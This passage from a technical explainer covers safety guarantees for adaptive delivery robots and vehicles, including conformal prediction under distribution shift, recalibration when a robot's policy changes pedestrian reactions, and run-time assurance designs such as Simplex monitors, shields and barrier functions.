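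Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, reduce how much the radius must grow. They measure an indicator of current conditions, such as traffic density, and use a generative model to produce synthetic prediction errors for those conditions. Each synthetic run gives one score, the largest scaled error over all steps and agents. The planner calibrates on these scores, then enlarges the radius to allow for the generative model's inaccuracy.

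They tested this in ten simulated environments with two moving obstacles, five of which the generative model had not seen in training. Calibration on the original data led to frequent safety violations when the vehicle planned only once, and synthetic data without enlargement also led to some. With enlargement, the planner reached its 90% coverage target in all ten environments with almost no violations. However, the shifts were mild, raising the obstacles' speed range by only 0.05 metres per second.

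Estimating the model's inaccuracy still requires some data from the new environment or from similar ones. Adding 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples also slowed planning from 42 milliseconds per step to as much as half a second, in which time a pedestrian walking at two metres per second covers a metre. The method also assumes one shift to a new set of conditions, whereas adaptive calibration can follow conditions that keep changing.

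| Remedy | What the makers must know | How cautious the robot becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | Nothing in advance, but they need enough new crossings | As cautious as the new conditions require, after a delay |
| Reweight | How common each situation has become | As cautious as the new mix requires, but a few records may determine the radius |
| Enlarge | An upper limit on the shift | Cautious enough for the worst case, even if it never happens |
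| Adapt online | Nothing in advance, but they must observe each outcome | Too bold at first, and it may then stop altogether |

### Covering a whole route

Prediction sets can have high coverage at individual steps and still miss at least once on most routes. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) addresses this problem for simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings. At each step, the agent has a set of plausible next moves, which should include the correct one. The method scores how poorly the agent rated the correct move, adjusts the score for the agent's confidence, and keeps only the worst score from each route. Calibrating on these scores gives a guarantee that covers all steps of a new route together, provided that whole routes are exchangeable.

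With a 90% target, calibration on individual steps covered the correct move in only 85% to 89% of steps in unfamiliar buildings on one benchmark. The route method covered it in 94% to 99%. But for one agent, the route method increased the average set from 2.6 moves to 6.7, which makes the set less useful for choosing what to do.

The method's whole-route coverage almost exactly matched its target when the calibration and test routes came from the same buildings. In unfamiliar buildings, it fell below the target in five of six combinations of agent and benchmark. Average coverage over steps was still above its own target, so someone checking only that average would have missed the shortfall.

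An agent can also ask for help when its set of possible moves is large. One agent succeeded on 71.2% of routes alone and on 91.1% when it asked at every step where the set had more than eight moves, which was 32.3% of steps. The simulated helper was always right and answered immediately. A delivery robot could ask a remote operator which street to take, but it wouldn't have time to ask how to avoid someone who has just stepped in front of it.

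### Rare events and the crossing that matters most

A 10% miss rate is far too high if a miss could injure someone. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, split conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 calibration runs to give a finite radius, and the delivery robot would need eleven months to collect that many. With exactly 9,999 runs, the radius is the largest error among them, so one person who tripped or one sensor fault could determine it.

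The remedies for shift also become less practical at this level. Enlarging the radius works only if the makers can show that fewer than 1 crossing in 10,000 has become completely different. Adaptive calibration would make the radius infinite after a single miss, and the robot would have to wait nearly a year for the roughly 10,000 successes needed to make it finite again.

Average coverage can also meet its target when the tube fails on the crossing that matters most. If every day the tube holds on 29 quiet crossings but fails on the one when school ends and the square is crowded, coverage is 96.7%, well above the 90% target.

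Adaptive calibration can make that crossing more dangerous. With a step size of 0.05, 29 successes in a row raise the working miss rate from 0.10 to 0.245. The radius drops from the 90th smallest calibration error to the 76th, so the tube is at its narrowest of the day when the robot meets the school crowd. The makers could prevent this by never letting the working rate rise above 0.10. The same calculation as before would then give a limit of six misses in any 30 crossings in a row, although the robot might spend much of a difficult day waiting.

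They could also calibrate crowded crossings separately, using the largest error among the people present. This would give a guarantee for crowded crossings as a group, but the robot makes only one a day. Getting a finite radius would take at least nine days for a 10% miss rate, 99 days for 1%, and more than 27 years for 1 in 10,000.

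## Planning when the robot's own updates change how people react

Recalibrating is harder after the robot changes its own policy than after an outside change in how people walk, such as during school holidays. Each new radius changes the robot's plan, which changes how people react and therefore the errors the radius was meant to cover.

Suppose the robot starts by avoiding a tube with a radius of 0.8 metres around each person's predicted path, which keeps it so far away that people hardly notice it. Nine in ten stay within 0.5 metres of their predicted paths, so recalibration reduces the radius to 0.5 metres. The robot then passes closer and people step aside, so the tube would now need a radius of 0.65 metres to cover nine in ten. The makers handled their data correctly, but they collected it when the robot kept farther away.

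Many navigation systems ignore this loop. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) notes that developers often train crowd-navigation policies as if pedestrians did not react to the robot, which encourages safe but conservative behaviour. Planners that recalibrate as they drive, such as Guo and colleagues' planner, respond only after errors have occurred. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues enlarge the radius before the robot uses the new policy around people.

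### Carrying a radius over to the next policy

Their method works in episodes. The robot repeats one policy many times, and the makers then use the results to choose the next. A policy here is a fixed sequence of commands for the whole crossing:

1. Start with a radius that is known to be safe, even if it is very cautious, and find the best plan that keeps the required distance from every path inside the tube.
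2. Run this plan many times and record how people move.
3. Calculate $q$, the error quantile under this plan, with the high-probability correction (again the 940th smallest of 1,000 errors).
4. Work out the most that the next plan could change anyone's path, and add that distance to $q$.
5. Replan with the new radius, and return to step 2.

Step 4 relies on *adversarially robust conformal prediction*, which gives guarantees for data that an adversary may alter by a limited amount. Here, the adversary is the robot's own policy update. If the update can shift each recorded path by at most $M$ metres, a tube of radius $q + M$ covers the shifted paths at least as often as a tube of radius $q$ covered the originals.

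To find $M$, the makers need limits on how strongly people react to the robot. Suppose the robot issues one speed command a second for five seconds, and the new plan changes each command by at most 0.2 metres per second. The robot is then never more than 1 metre from where the old plan would have put it. If each metre of difference changes a pedestrian's velocity by at most 0.1 metres per second, the pedestrian's position changes by at most $0.1 \times 1 \times 5 = 0.5$ metres. If errors under the old plan gave $q = 0.8$, the new plan needs a radius of $0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3$ metres.

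In general, $M = \beta \times$ (the largest change in any command). For a crossing of $T$ steps, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that one valid choice is

$$\beta = \left(L_{Yx}\,L_{Xu}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L_{Xx}^{\,t} + L_{Yu}\right)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L_{Yy}^{\,t}$$

Each $L$ bounds how much a change in one quantity can change another in a single step. $L_{Xu}$ and $L_{Xx}$ bound the effects of the robot's command and current position on its next position. $L_{Yx}$, $L_{Yu}$ and $L_{Yy}$ bound the effects of the robot's position, the robot's command and a pedestrian's own position on that pedestrian's next position. In the example, $L_{Xu} = L_{Xx} = L_{Yy} = 1$, $L_{Yx} = 0.1$ and $L_{Yu} = 0$, so $\beta = 2.5$.

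### The radius rule and the gain κ

The circularity reappears in step 4. The makers can't calculate $M$ without the next plan, and they can't compute that plan without the next radius, which includes $M$. They need a radius $r_{\text{new}}$ that satisfies

$$r_{\text{new}} \;\geq\; q + \beta\,\lVert \pi(r_{\text{new}}) - \pi_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

where $\pi(r)$ is the best plan for radius $r$ and the double bars give the largest change in any command.

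The makers can find the radius by bisection. They try a radius, compute the plan, check the inequality, and halve the search range. Ten trials narrow an 8-metre range to less than a centimetre, but each trial requires solving the whole planning problem. Bisection is reliable only if the acceptable radii form a single interval.

A closed-form rule avoids the search by assuming that the plan changes smoothly with the radius. Let $L_U$ be the most that any command can change for each metre of change in the radius. The *gain* $\kappa = \beta L_U$ then combines the planner's sensitivity with people's. With $\kappa = 0.6$, changing the radius by 1 metre can change people's paths by up to 0.6 metres. The inequality becomes $r_{\text{new}} \geq q + \kappa\,|r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}|$, and for $\kappa$ below 1 its smallest solution is

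$$r_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q + \kappa\, r_{\text{old}}}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q \leq r_{\text{old}} \\[2ex] \dfrac{q - \kappa\, r_{\text{old}}}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q > r_{\text{old}} \end{cases}$$

In a drone simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the radius was 8 metres, the measured quantile was 1.31 metres and the gain was 0.6. The new radius is $(1.31 + 0.6 \times 8)/1.6 \approx 3.82$ metres. Shrinking the radius by 4.18 metres may change the paths of the other drones, which stand in for people here, by up to $0.6 \times 4.18 \approx 2.51$ metres. The new radius is just enough to cover this change plus the measured quantile, since $1.31 + 2.51 = 3.82$.

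When the radius has to grow, the rule sets it above $q$, because people may also react to the increase. With a current radius of 0.8 metres and $q = 0.9$, the new radius is 1 metre if $\kappa = 0.5$ and 1.8 metres if $\kappa = 0.9$. At $\kappa = 1$, every metre added to the radius may cause another metre of error, so no radius is guaranteed to be large enough. The formula for shrinking the radius would still satisfy the inequality at any gain.

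The square from the start of the section shows the effect over several episodes. Assume that people react as strongly as $\kappa = 0.5$ allows, so the radius needed for 90% coverage rises by half a metre for every metre the robot's radius shrinks:

| Episode | Radius without correction (m) | Radius needed (m) | Radius with correction (m) | Radius needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
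| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both rules approach 0.6 metres, but without the correction the tube is too narrow in every other episode. The shortfall is largest in the first episode after the change.

The closed-form rule counts only the changes in commands that come from a new radius, which is a problem for a robot that retrains. If the nightly training produces a faster planner while the radius stays at 0.8 metres, $|r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}|$ is zero and the rule adds nothing. The makers would have to use the original inequality with the actual difference in commands. They would also have to do this for a new motion predictor, which changes where the planner expects people to be. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues keep the predictor fixed for simplicity and expect that updating it would need only small modifications.

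### Results with a pedestrian and with drones

The first simulation has one car and one pedestrian. The predictor assumes that the pedestrian walks in a straight line at a constant speed of 0.5, but the pedestrian also moves away from the car. The speed of this retreat is 0.1 at a distance of 3, 0.5 at a distance of 1, and approaches 1 as the distance approaches zero. The target is 90% coverage, and each episode has 1,000 runs.

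With the correction, the radius settled near 0.78 within a few episodes, the plan's cost fell, and coverage stayed above the target. Recalibrating without the correction made coverage fall to near zero in early episodes, probably because the wide initial radius kept the car too far away to disturb the pedestrian. The recorded errors were therefore small, and the next radius was far too narrow for a car driving closer.

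This is good evidence that the circularity can invalidate a correctly calculated radius, but weaker evidence that the theorem protects people. The simulated pedestrian always retreats, so a pedestrian who leaves the tube has usually moved out of the car's way, whereas a real one might step towards it. In the first version of the paper, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings sometimes violated the condition $\kappa < 1$. They estimated the gain around each plan and treated it as a number to tune, so the theorem doesn't fully guarantee the coverage they reported there.

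The drone simulation used 200 runs per episode. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre, which let the drone fly much more efficient routes. But every rule tested, with or without the correction, avoided all collisions, so the simulation can't show whether the correction made flying safer.

For several drones, the method uses the largest of the quantiles calculated for each one. This covers each drone separately at the chosen rate, but not all of them together. If five drones each leave their tubes in 10% of runs, and no two do so in the same run, half of all runs contain a miss. A single quantile calculated from the largest error among the drones in each run would cover them all together at the chosen rate.

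### Iterating without a bound on people's reactions

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate after each change of policy, but they smooth the radius instead of adding a bound on people's reactions. The new radius is a weighted average, for example 90% of the latest quantile plus 10% of the old radius. They tested this on simulated vehicles that plan around one another. With three vehicles, all using such radii and aiming for a 10% miss rate, the results were:

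| Method | Positions outside the radius | Collision rate | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrate repeatedly | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrate and retrain the predictor | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

In a two-vehicle test, calibrating once produced a radius that was too large. Only 0.3% of positions fell outside it, compared with a target of 15%, and the vehicle was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. So the makers can't assume that a reaction to the robot will always make an old radius too small.

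For a robot among people, the intermediate policies matter more than these final results because the robot has to drive with them too. In the two-vehicle test without retraining, the first calibrated radius gave no collisions. The second gave collisions in 6.5% of runs, the third in 2.5% and the fourth in 0.5%. The final policy was good, but Binny and Dixit's guarantee applies to the limit of this process, so it would not have ruled out the second policy.

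When the radius shrinks, the smoothing rule and the $\kappa$ rule have the same form. The $\kappa$ rule gives the new quantile a weight of $1/(1+\kappa)$, so a weight of 90% corresponds to a gain of about 0.11. In the drone example, that gain would have given a radius of 1.98 metres instead of 3.82. The two rules differ when the radius needs to grow. With an old radius of 0.8 metres and a new quantile of 0.9 metres, smoothing gives 0.89 metres, which is less than the new quantile.

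In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the robot makes a plan, simulates how the surrounding crowd would react, calibrates its prediction radii on the simulated paths and replans, up to ten times before it moves. This is fast enough for real-time use, and the robot doesn't have to try a doubtful plan on real people.

In 100 simulated tests with ten people, an average of 93% of predictions stayed within the radii for all five time steps, compared with 85% when the radii came from a crowd without a robot. Success rates were similar, at 98% and 99%. The formal guarantee holds only if the loop converges, meaning that people would react to the final plan as they did to the one before. Even then, it guarantees only that the robot keeps clear of everyone with probability at least $1 - \alpha N T$, where $\alpha$ is the miss rate, $N$ the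 number of people and $T$ the number of steps. At the test settings this bound is $1 - 0.05 \times 10 \times 5 = -1.5$, and a bound below zero provides no guarantee. A 90% guarantee would need a miss rate of 0.2% per person and step.

The same crowd model generated both the simulated reactions and the test crowd. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why one round of simulation worked as well as ten. Real people will differ from the model, and the calibration can't correct for this because it uses no data from real people.

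*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) instead trains a neural network to predict other agents' behaviour from the joint state of the robot and those agents, then adds conformal bounds on its errors. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that this approach divides the joint space into cells that each need data, so the data needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If four numbers describe the robot's position and speed relative to one pedestrian, ten intervals for each give 10,000 cells. A 10% miss rate requires at least nine crossings per cell, so the delivery robot would need 90,000 crossings, which would take more than eight years even if they were spread evenly across the cells.

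### Whether the radius settles

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' safety guarantee holds in each episode whether or not the radius ever settles. They prove convergence separately, under a stricter condition. If $e$ is the distance between the current radius and its eventual value, and $\eta$ is the error in the measured quantile, then after one episode

$$e_{\text{new}} \;\leq\; \frac{2\kappa}{1-\kappa}\,e_{\text{old}} + \frac{|\eta|}{1-\kappa}$$

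The first fraction is below 1 only when $\kappa < 1/3$. With $\kappa = 0.2$, it is 0.5, so the distance at least halves in each episode, apart from measurement error. With the drone study's gain of 0.6, the fraction is 3, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

The drones' radius still shrank steadily. The theorem's worst case comes from episodes where the radius has to grow. While the radius is shrinking, the fraction is only $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, or 0.75 for the drones. A radius that starts much too wide can therefore approach its final value at gains well above one-third, but the theorem doesn't rule out swings once the radius is close to that value.

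In Binny and Dixit's experiment with three vehicles and a fixed predictor, the radii nearly settled by the fourth round but began to oscillate when they ran more rounds. Stopping as soon as two successive radii are similar can therefore make an unstable process look settled. The second round had given the best balance, with 9.8% of positions outside the radius. Their convergence theorem requires the combined gain of calibration and planning to be below 1, but they did not measure that gain.

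Strong feedback also limits what any method can guarantee about the settled state, or equilibrium. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies predictors whose use changes the data, as when a bank's lending rule affects who later defaults. In the paper, $L$ limits how much the probability of any event can change per unit change in the predictor. If $L$ is 1 or more, no method with a fixed amount of data can guarantee coverage at equilibrium in every such environment, unless its prediction sets may include every possible outcome.

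Mahrous and Di Pietro's proof uses two hypothetical populations. In one, the true chance of an event is always slightly higher than the system predicts, and in the other it is slightly lower. Retraining pushes the prediction close to 1 in the first population and close to 0 in the second. But the two look almost the same at any one step, and for any fixed amount of data, Mahrous and Di Pietro can make the difference too small to detect reliably.

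When $L$ is below 1, the guarantee is possible, but the data needed grow roughly as $1/(1-L)^2$, to about four times as much at $L = 0.5$ and a hundred times as much at $L = 0.9$ as at $L = 0$. These figures don't translate directly to the robot, because $L$ measures changes in probability and $\kappa$ measures changes in metres. The result is compatible with the guarantee for each episode, which starts from a policy already known to be safe and doesn't require an equilibrium.

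### The limits on human reactions

The method depends on $\beta$, which grows quickly with the length of the crossing. Under the assumptions that gave 2.5 for five seconds, $\beta$ is 40 for twenty seconds, because the robot's position can differ by more and people have longer to react. If a difference in a pedestrian's own position can also grow by 10% each second, $\beta$ is about 3 for five seconds and 115 for twenty. Changing the robot's speed by 0.2 metres per second would then add 23 metres to the radius for the twenty-second crossing. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that this exponential growth can make the bound far too cautious, even for moderate horizons.

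They suggest estimating the sensitivities from data instead. The makers would run the planner at several radii, record how the commands and people's paths change, and take the steepest change they find. Under some conditions this gives a valid upper limit with a known chance of error. The makers must add that chance to the existing one, so if both are 5%, the confidence for an episode falls from 95% to 90%.

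These data are hard to collect safely because, to measure how people react at a smaller radius, the robot has to drive at that radius before anyone has certified it. A simulator avoids this danger. It can also replay the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, under two slightly different plans, whereas in the square each person crosses once and the makers see only one of the two reactions. But with a simulator, the guarantee again depends on simulated people.

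A finite $\beta$ may not exist, because people often choose between distinct options, such as crossing now or waiting. Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of the robot if it approaches at 1.19 metres per second but waits if it approaches at 1.21. This difference of 0.02 metres per second changes the pedestrian's position by perhaps 3 metres, which requires a $\beta$ of at least 150. The required $\beta$ grows without limit as the two speeds get closer to the one at which the pedestrian's choice switches.

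Planners make such choices too. A slightly larger radius may make the robot pass behind someone instead of in front, which changes many commands at once. The proof that $L_U$ exists assumes a convex planning problem, roughly one without separate competing routes. However, Huang and colleagues note that their collision-avoidance constraints make the problem non-convex. Bisection works better here because it uses the actual change in commands. If the new route differs greatly from the old one, the required radius increases accordingly, and the makers may have to keep the old route.

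Reactions also vary between people and over time. *Learning When to Adapt* proposes adjusting a robot's policy to an estimate of how reactive the pedestrians are. This could improve its driving, but a safety bound has to cover people who react more strongly than the estimate. The theorem assumes that people respond only to the current plan. After a month with a robot that always gives way, some pedestrians may start walking in front of it, even though the plan hasn't changed.

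The guarantee also requires a safe initial radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest one large enough for any plan the robot is allowed to use, but in a busy square this may leave no route. Later plans must also exist, and an enlarged radius can block every path. Because each policy is a fixed sequence of commands, the analysis doesn't cover a robot that replans partway through its route or has a safety filter that overrides its commands.

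### Confidence over many episodes

Each episode's guarantee holds with 95% confidence. Over twenty episodes, the 5% chances of a misleading calibration add up to 100%, so adding them gives no guarantee that all twenty policies meet the target.

Dividing an error budget among the episodes solves this with surprisingly little loss. For 95% confidence across all twenty, the budget is 5%, so each episode gets 0.25%. With 1,000 runs and a 10% miss rate, the makers would then take the 956th smallest error instead of the 940th.

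Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, build this division into their method. They start with a setting so cautious that it causes no loss, then relax it in steps. Each new setting must satisfy

$$\text{measured loss} + \text{sampling margin} + \tau \times (\text{change in the setting}) \;\leq\; \alpha$$

The last term accounts for people's reactions, much as $\kappa$ does, but in units of risk instead of metres. For the delivery robot, the setting could run from 1 (always wait) to 0 (never wait), with a 10% limit on violations. Suppose the violation rate estimated from the records is 2% at 0.8, the sampling margin is 4%, and $\tau$ is 0.2. Moving from 1 to 0.8 then adds 4%, which brings the total to 10%, so 0.8 is just acceptable.

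Li and colleagues set the sampling margin by dividing the allowed error by the largest number of steps the procedure could take, so that with high probability every setting along the way is safe. They tested the method on predicting credit defaults. Like $\beta$, $\tau$ must exceed the true strength of people's reactions. That strength is usually unknown, and they advise choosing $\tau$ from knowledge of the problem.

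For the delivery robot, the number of runs is a bigger obstacle than the confidence level. At thirty crossings a day, an episode of 1,000 runs takes more than a month, and twenty episodes take almost two years. Using 200 runs would shorten an episode to about a week, but $q$ would be the second-largest error recorded at the original 95% confidence. The runs must also be independent repeats of the same plan, so the robot would have to keep one policy for the whole episode rather than adopt a new one each morning, while the people in the square went on getting used to the robot.

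## Supervising an adapting controller while it runs

The delivery robot can keep adopting a new planner every morning if its makers limit what the planner can do instead of certifying it. A small supervisor that never learns checks each command before it reaches the motors, and takes over when necessary. Engineers call this *run-time assurance*. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for robots that use large language and vision models, which are too big to verify directly.

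### The Simplex architecture

The standard design, *Simplex*, has three parts. A learned controller normally drives the robot. A verified *fallback controller* does something much simpler, such as braking to a stop. A monitor switches between the two. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to replace controllers while a system was running, so frequent updates are close to its original purpose.

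The monitor relies on a *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the switching condition. At each step, the monitor computes the states that the proposed command could lead to by the next step. If all of them are recoverable, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately, while the current state is still recoverable.

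Safety then follows by induction. The robot starts in the recoverable region, which contains no unsafe states, and it never leaves because every command that passes the check or comes from the fallback keeps it there. The argument doesn't depend on any property of the learned controller, so it holds however the weights change, even if training ruins the network. SafeAdapt's certified box needs no interventions, but it has to restrict the weights.

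The argument assumes a correct model of how the robot and the people around it move, sensors that give the monitor those people's positions, a fallback that can always act, and a monitor that training doesn't change.

### When the fallback must take over

Suppose the fallback brakes to a stop. The robot's reaction distance, 3.95 metres in the earlier example, is then

$$D = 0.5 + v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + w\left(\tau + \frac{v}{a}\right)$$

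where $v$ is the robot's speed (1.5 metres per second), $\tau$ the delay before the brakes act (0.2 seconds), $a$ the deceleration (1.5 metres per second squared) and $w$ the pedestrian's top speed (2 metres per second). If the monitor checks ten times a second, the gap can shrink by another 0.35 metres between checks. The fallback must therefore take over as soon as the measured gap is below 4.30 metres.

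Suppose rain halves the deceleration to 0.75 metres per second squared. The robot now needs 6.70 metres, but the monitor still uses 4.30 and may hand over with only 3.95 metres left. About 1.1 seconds later, the gap reaches half a metre with the robot still moving at 0.85 metres per second, even though the software has worked as designed.

### Shields and barrier functions

Stopping the robot is excessive when a smaller correction would do. If someone is three metres away, for example, the same formula gives a maximum speed of about 1.1 metres per second. A *shield* blocks unsafe actions and lets the policy choose among the rest. It might block the robot from passing in front of this person but still allow it to wait or pass behind. A *safety filter* changes the command as little as possible, for example by lowering a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second to 1.1.

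Many filters use a *control barrier function*, $h$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter looks for the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\gamma h$$

so $h$ must fall more slowly as it nears zero. For a pedestrian standing $x$ metres ahead, $h$ could be $x - 0.5$, which falls at the robot's speed. The condition then becomes $v \leq \gamma(x - 0.5)$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, the robot may drive at 1.5 metres per second from 3.5 metres away, but at only 0.25 from one metre away. It slows smoothly and never crosses the half-metre line.

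The value of $\gamma$ has to suit the robot's brakes. With $\gamma = 2$, the robot could stay at full speed until it was 1.25 metres away, but would then have to brake at 3 metres per second squared, twice its limit. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of infeasibility among the main weaknesses of barrier-function filters. The search for a command may also take too long when the dynamics are complicated, and small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors.

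The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for a nearby action that a safety critic rates as safe, and uses a fallback policy if it finds none. Both the critic and the fallback policy are learned, so each needs separate evidence that it is reliable.

### When the model of the robot is wrong

Tests by Jäger and colleagues show how much a supervisor depends on its model. Their parcel-delivery robot is designed to travel along pavements at up to 1.5 metres per second and must stay within one metre of its planned path. The fallback is a conventional path follower, whose ability to recover depends on how sharply the path bends. A single region of recoverable states that covered every bend would be small, so the monitor would take over too often. Jäger and colleagues therefore use closed-loop reachability to certify a separate region for each range of curvature before the robot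 sets off. While the robot drives, the monitor checks the curvature of the path ahead and accepts only states that lie in every matching region.

The monitor can also choose between two fallback settings, one with a larger recoverable region and one that recovers faster. Certifying each setting took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The run-time check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, in a 50-millisecond control cycle.

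In a simulation based on the same equations as the proof, looking one step ahead kept the robot within its limit in all 4,000 runs, even though an injected fault reversed the steering. The physical robot needed to look much further ahead. These figures combine nine pairings of fallback setting and curve:

| Look-ahead (seconds) | Takeovers | Violations of the one-metre limit | Largest deviation (metres) |
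|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 |
| 0.50 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 |

The equations leave out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. A longer look-ahead made up for these omissions, but Jäger and colleagues found the right length by trial, so the proof doesn't cover that choice. They then let a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot round an urban track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres from the path. The fallback took over about once per run, not counting activations at the start and end, which they excluded. The safety requirement concerned only the path, so these runs aren't evidence that the robot is safe around pedestrians.

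Nesti and colleagues also set their limits by experiment, on a rover that slid on a laboratory floor. As obstacles get closer, the monitor caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and then stops the rover until a person releases it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between laser scans. They kept the side limits small because the corridor was only two metres wide and larger limits would have caused many needless stops.

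A fallback that adjusts to conditions might avoid some of this guesswork. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) argue in *Real-DRL* that a fixed fallback can't guarantee safety when its model no longer matches real conditions, as in freezing rain. In their design, a policy learns on a physical four-legged robot while a physics-based controller, updated in real time, stands ready to take over. The policy has control only in an inner part of the safe set, which leaves a margin for delays in computation, communication and the motors. But updating the fallback brings back part of the original problem, because someone has to show that each new version is still safe.

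### What the monitor can see

A monitor that relied on the learned motion predictor would be affected by its mistakes. Nesti and colleagues therefore built a rover monitor that uses only the laser scanner and runs in a separate virtual machine that the learned software can't alter. To simulate an attack, they doubled the learned controller's speed commands. The monitor capped the speed where necessary, and the rover still finished its course. For a robot that retrains itself, this kind of separation is a practical way to build the protected layer.

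Strict separation can make the monitor needlessly conservative. An earlier design for cars, Perception Simplex, has a laser-based detector that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and algorithm. This gives a speed at which the car can always stop for a stationary obstacle. But the detector has no information about lanes, so the car may also brake for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

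*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the learned system's lane markings, and proves that this preserves the original guarantee against missed obstacles as long as lane detection works and neither detector depends on the other. The safety layer must not use anything that feeds the learned obstacle detector, because one fault there could then cause both to fail.

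Sharing lane markings between the controller and the safety layer adds risk when the lane and obstacle detectors both fail. Suppose a lane fault causes an accident with probability 0.2, an uncorrected missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.9, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer half the time. If both faults occur, the accident probability is 0.2 with separate layers, 0.56 with shared lane markings and 0.92 with no safety layer.

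Bansal and colleagues simulated a parked obstacle that the learned detector missed, with ten runs per design. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned system hit it every time, and both safety designs, Perception Simplex and the new one, always stopped. When it was in the next lane, there were no collisions, but Perception Simplex finished one route in ten and the new design finished seven. In a separate simulator, the safety layer sent the planner information about the obstacle so that it could replan, and the car finished 29 of 39 routes.

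The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it offers little protection to a pedestrian walking towards the delivery robot. Retraining could also make the two detectors less independent if they shared network layers, because one bad update could then affect both.

### Predicting safety from camera images

Some robots turn camera images directly into steering commands, so the monitor has no distances or speeds to check. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) instead estimate the chance that the system will be safe a given number of steps ahead. In their main design, one network predicts how the scene will develop and another evaluates whether the predicted scene is safe. They tested several versions on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole-balancing task and a small physical car.

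Yes-or-no predictions of safety were unreliable. For the racing car, the most accurate predictor labelled 18% of unsafe outcomes as safe when predicting 60 steps ahead, and 36% at 180 steps. Probabilities are more useful because conformal prediction can bound their error. Mao and colleagues sort the predictions into groups and bound the difference between the average predicted chance of safety and the share of cases that turn out safe. The bounds held about 96% of the time for both simulated systems and 98.5% for the physical car, against a target of 95%.

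For the racing car, the average bound was 0.09, so even if every prediction in a typical group were 100%, the guaranteed share of safe cases would be only 91%. The guarantee also applies to the group as a whole, so it can't establish whether the robot is safe at a particular moment. Such a monitor could give an early warning, but it couldn't replace a verified switching condition.

A new planner can also invalidate the calibration through a policy-induced shift. One version of the judging network adds a further complication by adjusting its own weights for each image. It trains without labels to make its predictions confident and consistent across altered copies of the image. On forecast racing-car images unlike its training data, this reduced the share of unsafe scenes it classified as safe from 53% to 7%. But this training can also increase confidence in a wrong prediction, and any lasting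 change to the monitor is an update that needs approval.

### Outside the approved conditions

An *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is approved to operate. If the delivery robot's domain covers only dry weather, ice may invalidate both the proof for its fallback and the evidence for its planner. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) propose a method for such cases, called SAVE, in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*. They tried it on a simplified model of an autonomous ship among crewed vessels.

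SAVE divides the ship's surroundings into situations, such as "no large vessels, a few small ones, and a short time to collision". A Markov chain describes how one situation leads to the next, with probabilities that depend only on the current situation. The chain ends in one of two kinds of failure: too little time to react or a near collision. The initial probabilities come from test data, and SAVE updates them as the ship sails.

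At run time, a probabilistic model checker calculates the chance of each failure within the next 50 situations. If either chance is above its limit, SAVE finds the situation that exceeds the limits by the most and changes the model so that the ship stops there. It then recalculates the chances, and may exclude up to four situations this way.

Vázquez and colleagues randomly changed the probabilities to create 20 variants, and the fixed controller broke at least one limit in every variant. SAVE found an acceptable controller for 14 of them. But the limits were very loose, allowing a 99% chance of too little time to react and a 95% chance of a near collision. If every situation carried the same risk, a ship could meet the near-collision limit while having a near collision in about one situation in 17. The experiment shows that the cycle of updating, checking and adapting can run on a small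 model, but it is weak evidence that the ship would be safe.

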